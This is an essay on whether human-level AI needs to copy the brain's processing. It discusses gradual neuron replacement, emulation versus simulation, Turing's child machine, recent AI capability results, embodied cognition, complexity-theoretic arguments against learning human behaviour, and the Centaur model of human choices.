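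The argument assumes that each replacement part reproduces everything the neuron does that matters to the rest of the brain. Reproducing its electrical pulses would not be enough. Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and can spread a tenth of a millimetre or more, so it reaches cells the neuron is not connected to. Neurons also grow and withdraw branches over months, and the replacements would have to change their connections in the same way.

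A replacement doesn't have to copy all of a neuron's chemistry, and doing so in another material might be impossible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a silicon duplicate of a human being would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand. The replacement has to copy only the effects that matter, but the thought experiment doesn't specify which effects matter. It also assumes that errors don't accumulate, but a hundred billion slightly inaccurate parts might make a noticeable difference even if one part doesn't.

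Gradual replacement is therefore not independent evidence that copying is possible. It does show that a perfect substitute for each neuron would be enough, so researchers can start with a more manageable problem than copying a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom consider gradual replacement harder in practice than scanning a dead brain, because the equipment would have to connect to the tissue of a working brain on a microscopic scale.

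Most philosophical objections to gradual replacement are about consciousness. In a version by Searle, quoted in *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, a patient goes blind but hears their own voice report a red object. Their experience eventually shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that each replacement cuts off part of a living stream of consciousness, but accepts that the final machine would flawlessly simulate conscious behaviour. Neither objection counts against human-level AI. The 2026 paper also cites Milinkovic and Aru's claim that biological computation is "scale-inseparable". This could be a more serious problem for gradual replacement, because if it is true, a chip might not be able to do a neuron's job.

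### Whether a calculated copy shares the brain's processing

A program that behaved like a person would satisfy Chalmers, but very hard AI also has to work the way the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom define this further requirement mathematically. If *x*(*t*) is the brain's state at step *t* and *I* is its input, the next state is *x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and the output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A simulation only has to match the outputs, within some tolerance, but an emulation must also have states that correspond one-to-one with the brain's and change by the same rule *f*.

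A machine that looked up its responses in a gigantic table, listing the right response to every possible history of inputs, would simulate the brain without emulating it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a stricter test that also compares the mechanisms behind the states. In a simple example, the test distinguishes a system with feedback from a lookup table, which comparing inputs and outputs cannot do. But the paper acknowledges that requiring an exact match is too strict for realistic systems.

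An emulation that met Sandberg and Bostrom's definition would follow the same procedure as the brain at the chosen level of detail. That would be enough for very hard AI unless the machine must also undergo the brain's physical process.

Even then, engineers could try to build a replica. A network of artificial neurons could exchange real pulses instead of just calculating the traffic between neurons, although each part might use a small computer internally. Farisco and colleagues report a similar distinction in integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Under this theory, a digital simulation of a brain could not be conscious, but a silicon machine made of neuron-like parts could be. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle also denied that running a program is enough for thinking, but wrote that it might be possible to build a thinking machine out of silicon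 chips or vacuum tubes.

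## The view that human-level AI does not need to copy the brain

People who think human-level AI does not need to copy the brain judge intelligence by what a system achieves, and regard the brain's processing as one way of achieving it. To them, a machine that reasoned, planned and conversed as well as a person would be as intelligent as a person, however it worked.

Turing argued for part of this view in 1950. People thought it important that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. But Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century and never finished, would have run on wheels and cards. It could in principle have done the same calculations as an electronic computer, only far more slowly, so electricity can't be essential to them. Turing recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead of electrical similarities. His argument is a reason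 not to care what a machine is made of, but a machine that used the brain's procedures would still have the kind of similarity he recommended looking for.

Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) quotes a thought experiment about visitors from another planet who impress us with their mathematics and poetry but turn out to have no brains, only a mixture of gases. Most people would probably still say that the visitors think. If they do, thinking doesn't require a brain, although it might require something that digital computers lack.

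Rapaport defines AI research as the study of how much of cognition is computable. He prefers "cognition" to "intelligence" because it covers perception, memory, language and planning, not just what very bright people are good at. On this definition, AI can succeed gradually, as researchers find programs for one ability after another. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that an ability is not computable, and that no such proof about cognition is generally accepted. He concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI won't succeed, which is weaker than saying that it will.

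This puts the burden of proof on the critics, but an ability could be computable and still take too long to compute. And even if all of cognition is computable, that only means some program can produce the right results, perhaps in a different way from the brain.

### Educating a machine

Turing thought that a program would need about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would have needed about fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. To speed this up, he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that the first program could be short.

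Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. Experimenters would teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He thought the process should be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

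The teacher could use rewards and punishments, but Turing saw that these convey very little information. Suppose a pupil has to discover a 250-word poem by asking yes-or-no questions, and each word is equally likely to be any of 1,024. Each answer at best halves the possibilities, so a word takes ten answers and the poem takes 2,500. Turing therefore also wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. He taught one child machine a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

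Engineers now make language models in a broadly similar way. They train a network whose connections start with random strengths, instead of writing its abilities by hand. Predicting text also gives the network much more information than rewards would, because the next word shows the right answer, not merely that a guess was wrong. The resemblance to a child is loose, though, since no child reads more than a tiny fraction of the text these models train on.

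Educating a machine avoids much of the difficulty of defining the mind, because the teacher only has to recognise good answers. But Turing added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so a well-educated machine could reach human level without anyone knowing whether it works as a brain does.

### Aircraft and birds

People who think AI can ignore the brain often compare AI with aviation. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, yet they fly faster and carry more than any bird. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020) makes this comparison, but also suggests that biology may be the fastest guide.

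The recent history of AI partly supports the comparison. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that engineers working on speech and language once favoured recurrent networks, which were inspired by the brain. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries an internal state forward to the next. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent loops and works in separate time steps. Although it is much less like a brain, it soon became the dominant design.

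The comparison with flight is less helpful for deciding what engineers can leave out. Anyone can see whether a machine flies, and the same theory of lift applies to birds and aircraft. Intelligence has no equally simple test, and researchers have no comparable theory of it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's article, researchers want principles that hold "both in tissue and in silicon" but have "a muddle of details" instead. Without such a theory, nobody can be sure which features of the brain are essential to intelligence.

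Language models also take more from people than aeroplanes take from birds, because engineers train the models on enormous amounts of human writing. A model may pick up human habits of reasoning from this text even though its network is unlike a brain. So the success of language models shows that engineers can do without the brain's design, but leaves open whether they could also do without human examples.

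An airliner can fly, but it can't land on a twig or feed on insects as a swallow can. We would therefore learn little from it about whether engineers could build a machine that flies the way a swallow does. Similarly, we would learn little from a human-level AI that didn't copy the brain about whether very hard AI, which does work the way the brain does, can be built.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

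METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

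A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days, however long the model itself takes. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof that month after finding it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026)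 that they certified it as correct the day after its release. Alpöge, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof does not show what Claude can do alone.

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a program that tried symbols at random. The proof is therefore strong evidence of how well Claude performs, but it provides no evidence about whether Claude works like a brain. The same is true of METR's results, which measure whether a model completes a task, not how it does so.

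General-purpose models do less well when they have to control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Robots with purpose-built software may do better, but most adults control their own bodies without special training. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Moravec's observation that it is easier to give computers adult performance on intelligence tests than the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

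Whether human-level AI has already arrived depends largely on which tasks count. The case for saying yes is that one model can converse on almost any subject, write complicated software and contribute to new mathematics. To count as human-level, it only has to perform within the human range, and in these fields it is near the top of that range or beyond it. This case is strong if "mental tasks" means the things people do at a desk.

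The case for saying no is that human intelligence also includes seeing, moving and learning quickly from experience. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* points out that modern AI lags far behind people and other animals on some tasks. Sharwood Smith (2026), in *Mind versus machine*, thinks people are too ready to credit AI with superior intelligence, much as they unthinkingly credit animals with human feelings. That warning is fair for conversation, where a fluent machine can seem cleverer than it is, but it applies less to working software or a computer-checked proof.

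Neither side needs to know how the machine works, so the answer would not settle whether very hard AI is possible.

### Whether intelligence is all in the brain

Mitchell rejects the assumption that intelligence needs no body, which many people who want to copy the brain share with people who want to ignore it. Two early AI researchers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a digital computer, has all that general intelligence requires. Later researchers replaced symbols with neural networks but, according to Mitchell, still treated the body as irrelevant. Mitchell compares their networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data and sends out instructions without acting in the world.

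Evidence for the opposite view, embodied cognition, comes from several fields. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control thinking are extensively connected to those that control sensation and movement. Psychologists and linguists have found signs that people understand many abstract ideas through bodily ones, as when someone "grasps" an argument or "leans towards" a conclusion. Mitchell adds that emotions and social biases help to make human intelligence possible, and that there is no evidence from psychology or neuroscience that "pure rationality" could exist without them.

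Turing had been less worried about bodies. He thought a child machine could do without legs or eyes, and gave the example of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, whose education shows that a pupil can learn as long as pupil and teacher can communicate somehow. But Keller could touch things and move around, so her example shows that intelligence doesn't depend on sight or hearing, but leaves open whether it needs a body.

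Mitchell's evidence is about how humans think, and it does not show that every intelligent system must think that way. Claude has no body, and it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of embodied cognition could reply that Claude learned from the writing of people with bodies, and so benefited indirectly from their experience. If so, a machine can get that benefit without having a body of its own.

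Some of Mitchell's examples are also out of date. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies proving much harder to develop than expected, but they are now common. The robot test fits the argument better, because one would expect a lack of bodily experience to matter for controlling a body.

The objection is more serious for very hard AI. If people reason abstractly with parts of the brain that also control seeing and moving, a machine with the same kind of processing needs those parts too, and something for them to control. A simulated body might be enough. A machine that had never had a body, real or simulated, would probably not reason the way people do, even if it reached the same conclusions.

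### Similar outputs and similar insides

In Turing's example of the imitation game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. A person adding from right to left could get Turing's figure by forgetting to carry a one from the tens to the hundreds. A computer could get it by finding the correct sum in a millionth of a second, subtracting 100 and waiting. Its mistake and delay would look human, although it had done nothing like what the person did.

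Ying and colleagues make the same point about AI in general, and it applies to Centaur, the model trained to predict people's choices. To find out whether two systems work alike, researchers have to compare their internal workings.

They usually do this by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and recording the activity in both. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's internal features that predicts the brain's response. If the features are *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the prediction is *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + …. They choose the weights to fit some of the recordings, then test how well the same weights predict the rest.

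Some networks that nobody designed as models of the brain do well by this measure. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes artificial networks for vision as the best current account of how the brain's visual system works. The networks' features predicted the activity of neurons, but when researchers at the university tested the reverse, the neurons predicted many of the features poorly.

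For example, suppose a network tracks an object's outline, its colour and the texture behind it, while a neuron responds only to the outline. The network's features can predict the neuron's response perfectly, with colour and texture given zero weight, but the neuron's response can't predict the colour or texture. Someone who tested only how well the network predicts the neuron would conclude that the two systems match, and would miss two of the three features the network tracks. Poor prediction of the network from the neuron doesn't prove that the network and the brain differ, though, because unrecorded neurons might respond to colour and texture.

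Researchers can use the same method to compare language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening, and the results have the same limits. A good fit shows that the model contains information that also affects the brain's activity. This is a meaningful result, because most possible programs would contain no such information. But it does not show that the model and the brain work the same way. A sundial's shadow predicts the position of a clock's hour hand, even though a sundial has no gears. Similarly, a language model and a brain that process the same sentence may resemble each other because both depend on the sentence, even if they process it through different steps.

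The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. The models could help researchers choose experiments. But to show that a model uses the same procedure as the brain, researchers would need to find cases where rival procedures behave differently, as Marr and Poggio's two accounts of depth vision did.

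Both a network's design and its training can affect how closely it resembles the brain. SciTechDaily's *Johns Hopkins Study Challenges Billion-Dollar AI Models* describes an experiment that compared variants of three common network designs with brain activity. Mick Bonner, who led the work, concluded that more brain-like designs give AI systems "a very advantageous starting point", and pointed out that people learn to see from very little data. So engineers who care only about performance may still have a reason to borrow from the brain.

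### Which features of the brain are worth copying

Kayson Fakhar and Duncan Astle think engineers should be wary of copying the brain's wiring. According to Sharwood Smith's summary, their article *Embracing the suboptimal organization of the human brain* (2026) criticises researchers for assuming that the brain's complex wiring must be better than anything in AI. The brain makes compromises, such as balancing performance against energy use, and Fakhar and Astle warn that "duplicating the brain's connectivity risks copying its irrelevant compromises".

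Earlier modelling by one of them, Fakhar's *Communication versus computation* (2025), supports this. It simulated networks whose regions compete to influence one another and compared them with real brain networks. The best simulated networks did better than the real ones and came closer to the "Pareto front", the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. For example, a network is not on the front if another sends signals just as fast with less wiring. However, the networks were compared on only a few goals, and a real brain has to meet many others, such as growing from an embryo and surviving injury.

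*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found something similar in fruit flies. It compared a model with the fly's actual wiring to models with partly randomised wiring. Some of the randomised models were more accurate at visual tasks, but only because they broke limits that a living fly has to respect. Among designs that kept to those limits, the fly's wiring was close to the best. Copying it would therefore be a reasonable choice only for an engineer working under similar limits.

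Computers also have limits, and some resemble the brain's. *Beyond scaling* compares the space that long connections take up in a brain with the resources that attention uses in a transformer, which relates every token in a text to every other. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million such pairings, and a text of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. In both brains and transformers, the resources needed for communication grow faster than those needed for computation. Engineers reduce the resources needed for communication by leaving out most of the long-range links, which the paper likens to what primate brains do.

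Some of the ways the brain saves resources even seem to improve performance. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that penalising long connections in artificial networks, or encouraging the networks to have fewer connections, has made them more efficient, more robust and better at generalising. Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues applied physical constraints to an artificial network and found that it developed some features of real brains, according to MRC CBU's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023). So engineers may not need to copy these features, because a machine given the same problem and constraints as the brain may develop some of them by itself.

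Energy is the best practical reason to study the brain. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. An engineer could accept everything Fakhar and Astle say about wiring and still want to know how brains use so little energy.

Sharwood Smith agrees with much of their criticism but thinks both sides look for inspiration at the wrong level. He thinks engineers should study how the mind is organised, which is closer to Marr's middle level than to the hardware. His own model divides the mind into eleven systems, five for the senses and six for other functions, including concepts, emotions and movement. Each system stores information in its own code, and there is no central controller. He leaves the details of applying the model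 to AI to people with more expertise, so it is not yet clear that it would improve a machine.

Ying and colleagues want human-like AI for a different reason. They say people find it easier to work with a machine when they can predict what it will do. They also note that some questions, such as whether a remark is funny, have no correct answer apart from what people think. But they say that copying human errors may be counterproductive for proving theorems.

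People who want only human-level AI can therefore choose which features of the brain to copy. People who want very hard AI have less choice, because the compromises may be part of how the brain processes information. If people remember the gist of a conversation and forget the wording because storage takes a lot of resources, a machine that remembered every word might perform better, but it would not remember the way people do.

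## Can an unknown system be learned from its behaviour?

Companies train language models on text that people have written, so the models learn from human behaviour without access to human brains. Could a machine trained this way behave like a person, and would it then work the way a brain does? Both questions are partly mathematical, and computer scientists have been proving theorems about learning unknown machines from their behaviour since the 1950s.

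### Experiments on a sealed box

Imagine a sealed box with a button and a lamp. The lamp is off at first. It stays off after the first press, comes on after the second and goes off after the third, and then the pattern repeats. The simplest mechanism that would do this is a wheel with three positions, one of which lights the lamp.

Someone who presses the button 300 times will see the pattern 100 times. But a box with a counter inside could follow the same pattern for 300 presses and then stay dark forever. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one.

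Moore's result holds only if there is no limit on how many states the machine may have. If the investigator knows that the box has at most three, four presses are enough to predict the lamp from then on. The lamp is off at the start, then off, on, off and off after the four presses. The first two states are both dark, but they must be different, because a press leads from the first to another dark state and from the second to a lit one. The lit state is the third, so the dark state after the third press must be one of the first two. If it were the second, the fourth press would light the lamp. The lamp stays off, so the third press returned the box to its first state, and the box will keep repeating the same three states.

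In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed how to learn such a machine efficiently without knowing the limit. The learner may test any sequence of inputs from a fresh start, and may propose a complete description of the machine. A teacher either accepts the description or gives a sequence for which it is wrong. A learner who has pressed the box's button once might propose that the lamp never lights. The teacher replies that it lights after two presses. A few more tests show that the machine needs three states, and the next proposal is right. Each correction reveals at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states takes fewer than *n* corrections, and the number of tests grows only polynomially.

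The corrections are important. A lock with a six-digit code has only eight states: seven for the number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six, and one for having made a mistake. A single correction from a teacher reveals the code, but without a teacher the learner may have to try almost a million codes, because a wrong code gives no clue to the right one.

Nobody can act as this kind of teacher for a brain, but Angluin showed that random tests can partly take the teacher's place. A description that passes enough of them is probably right about most inputs of the kind tested. Two other difficulties are more serious. Experimenters can't restart a person from the same state, since people remember the last test. A brain also has far too many states for a method that has to find them one by one. Even 300 on-off switches have 2<sup>300</sup> combined states, or about 10<sup>90</sup>,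 so such a method would be useless even for most electronic devices. A practical learner has to exploit some regularity in how the states are organised.

### Many candidates and hard candidates

The number of tests needed to identify a system depends on how many candidates each test can eliminate. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches, and a buzzer sounds whenever any of the switches connected to it is on. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to choose which switches are connected, about as many as there were candidates for Turing's program. Yet an investigator can find the right one in 1,000 tests by turning on one switch at a time, because each test eliminates half of the remaining candidates. A lock with 1,000 switches that opens at only one setting also has 2<sup>1000</sup> candidates, but each failed attempt eliminates only one of them.

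Even with a huge number of candidates, the amount of data needed can be practical. A rule that is wrong about more than 1% of inputs has a chance of less than 0.99<sup>70,000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>305</sup>, of fitting 70,000 random examples. If there are 10<sup>301</sup> candidates, the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is at most about 1 in 10,000. A candidate that fits them all is therefore almost certainly right about at least 99% of new inputs chosen in the same way. Turing's program could have supplied 70,000 replies in 39 hours.

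Finding a candidate that fits may take far too much computing, even for some simple kinds of rule. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant considered a learner that sees random examples and can't choose them. They showed that if certain problems in cryptography, such as factoring the product of two large primes, are as hard as people think, then no efficient method can learn every Boolean formula (a rule built from "and", "or" and "not"), or even do slightly better than guessing. The same is true of finite-state machines, which Angluin's learner can handle because it chooses its inputs and receives corrections.

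Their argument uses ciphers that let anyone encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt their own messages to make as many pairs of original and encrypted messages as they like. The rule for decrypting is short for someone who knows the key, but if the eavesdropper could learn it from these examples, the cipher would not be secure. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later showed, under similar assumptions, that Boolean formulas remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose the examples.

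These theorems support Copeland and Proudfoot's suspicion that Turing's program was hard to work out because it imitated a cipher machine. They do not establish that brains are hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant showed only that some formulas cannot be learned efficiently, and the formulas they used come from ciphers. To apply the result to people, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains something equally hard to learn.

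### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like machine by training it on human behaviour. They accept for the sake of argument that the mind is a kind of computation. They give Ingenia perfect data and any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

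Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has the following parts:

1. A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, and a behaviour *b* is another binary string.
2. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situations and behaviours as she likes from a distribution *D*, which represents what people might do.
3. For each situation, some set *B<sub>s</sub>* of the possible behaviours *B* is human-like.
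4. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

In symbols, the probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>* must be at least |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*). The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. Suppose *n* is 100, *d* is 2, and there are four possible behaviours, only one of which is human-like in any situation. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, so Ingenia succeeds if her program is right 25.01% of the time. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, but her chance of success must also not be negligible.

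The proof that this is intractable relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives random pairs, each made up of a string *x* and a single digit *y*, and must decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either a fast program of at most a given size always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program of that size, fast or slow, predicts it noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

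Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. They assume that Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Ingenia could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour. Ingenia could then run it several times, test the resulting programs on new pairs and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that does better than chance. If none exists, every program it finds will do about as well as guessing. Ingenia could therefore tell the two cases apart efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

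They conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but behaves differently from a person in an enormous number of situations. They say the same about models of broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building the mind out of separately learned parts would not help, because if engineers could learn the parts and combine them efficiently, they would have an efficient way to learn the whole.

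### Whether the theorem is about people

The proof needs a method that works for whatever pairs Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even if they resemble nothing a person would do. This is the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). The informal description takes *D* to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets *D* be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on arbitrary data would satisfy the informal description, and Perfect-vs-Chance would give no contradiction.

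Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone playing chess nearly always makes a legal move, and someone writing English seldom produces a random string of letters. A learner can use this structure, much as the investigator of the switch panel uses the fact that each switch either sounds the buzzer or doesn't. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a set of logical conditions true. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but easy if each condition involves only two variables, so we can't infer from the difficulty of the general problem whether a particular case is hard.

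Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning things that machines can already learn. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The proof would then imply that no efficient method can learn to label the photographs, but engineers trained a network to do this in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones.

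This objection is decisive against the theorem as a result about human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues present the difficulty of Ingenia's task as a minimum, because real engineers have worse data and less freedom. But the proof also makes the task harder by requiring a method that can learn anything, so it doesn't give a minimum for a method that only has to learn what people do. The theorem still holds as a result about learning in general if the standard assumptions about complexity are true.

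The proof might be repaired by noting that people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including a cipher, which would mean that human behaviour contains functions nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and learning may be easy if the training data include these. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, no machine or person could predict the encrypted message, but a human-level machine wouldn't need to. It would only have to be able to encrypt messages of its own.

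Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned. It may or may not have enough structure for that, and no theorem settles the question. Success also depends on a learner's inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some kinds of rule over others. Image networks learned ImageNet partly because their design suits pictures. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a bias that suits all of human behaviour.

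In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If a physical process produced human beings, and no physical process can do so efficiently, then either the standard assumptions about complexity are wrong or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This is suggestive, but Ingenia's problem is different, because evolution selected animals for survival and had no examples of human behaviour to match. Children are a better example, because they learn to speak and act like the people around them within a few years. Something with the right starting point can therefore learn human behaviour. But children start with a human brain, and it is unclear whether engineers can supply a suitable starting point.

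Van Rooij and Guest have since restated the theorem without answering this objection. Their 2026 article *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* says that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, and cites the 2024 proof. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. That condition still allows countless distributions that have nothing to do with people.

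### Centaur

Experiments give some idea of how learnable human behaviour is. The most ambitious produced Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took the choices of 60,092 people in experiments on gambling, memory, learning, planning and other topics, and wrote out each session as text. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and left its 70 billion parameters unchanged. They trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training scored the model on how well it predicted people's choices, not the instructions.

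Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in its training data. One used a story about magic carpets instead of the usual one about spaceships. Another added a third option to a game that had previously offered two. A third used logic questions, and no experiment in the training data had covered logical reasoning. The paper reports the results as average log-likelihoods, which the table converts into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice the person made.

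| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur's 66% in an experiment it had never seen is well above the 33% that blind guessing among three options would give. Its predictions for logical reasoning were much poorer. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. It had also learned something about people in particular. In a separate test using simple economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial player designed to have similar statistics.

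This is far more than the slight advantage over chance that Ingenia needed, although only for a narrow range of behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest allow for this, saying that AI systems may predict people's behaviour in clearly bounded tasks but not across the whole range of human thought. They may be right, but their claim needs evidence from broader tasks, because the theorem does not support it.

The most informative criticism of Centaur concerns how it behaves when it has to make its own choices. Suppose someone picks the left-hand button 55 times and then the right-hand one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the last 99 choices. If the same program made its own choices, starting with the left-hand button, it would never switch. It predicts well because each prediction uses the person's previous choice.

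In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used three tasks to test both how well Centaur predicts choices and how it behaves when it makes its own. In the first task, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 choices. People usually switch options within a few tries of such a swap. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the worse option until the end. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but behaved more like people. The choices to be predicted in this task came from a simple learning formula, so the comparison with people is indirect, but the other two tasks used human data.

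In one of these, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they discover. Centaur did not, although its training data included the task. The last task, which was not in its training data, was a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by continuing to apply the old rule and by failing to apply the new one consistently.

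Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur make its own choices in the exploration task, and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore about as much. Both results can be correct, because Binz and colleagues compared overall scores and amounts of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how good the choices were at each stage of the game, which can differ even when the averages are similar. Even so, Centaur's failure to switch after a run of losses is a serious fault in a model of human learning, and it shows that good prediction does not guarantee human-like behaviour, let alone human-like processing.

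An imperfect imitation can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and ran them on 25 participants at a time, all simulated by Centaur. The agents built theories from the results, and the researchers tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. They concluded that theories based on simulated data can generalise to humans.

### Predicting people and explaining them

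Binz and colleagues hope that Centaur will lead to a unified theory of how people think. They also report that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did in a study of 94 people playing a decision game. Critics reply that neither this result nor Centaur's success at predicting behaviour makes it a theory of the mind.

Van Rooij and Guest compare such models to tide tables. People could predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes them, and a table of high-water times does not explain why tides happen. In their view, a network trained on human choices is a compressed table that estimates the missing entries. They add that a laboratory task tests only part of an ability. Making decisions involves much more than choosing between two buttons, so even a perfect model of the button task would not be a theory of decision-making.

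*Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could be trained on behaviour that isn't human. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that Centaur performs many different tasks. A person in a memory experiment remembers things and a person in a gambling experiment gambles, but in both cases Centaur continues a story about someone in an experiment.

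The tide-table comparison slightly understates what Centaur can do. Centaur made reasonable predictions for experiments that were new to it, whereas a tide table for Dover can't predict the tides in a port where nobody has measured them. But the critics are right that predicting behaviour doesn't establish the mechanism that produces it. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

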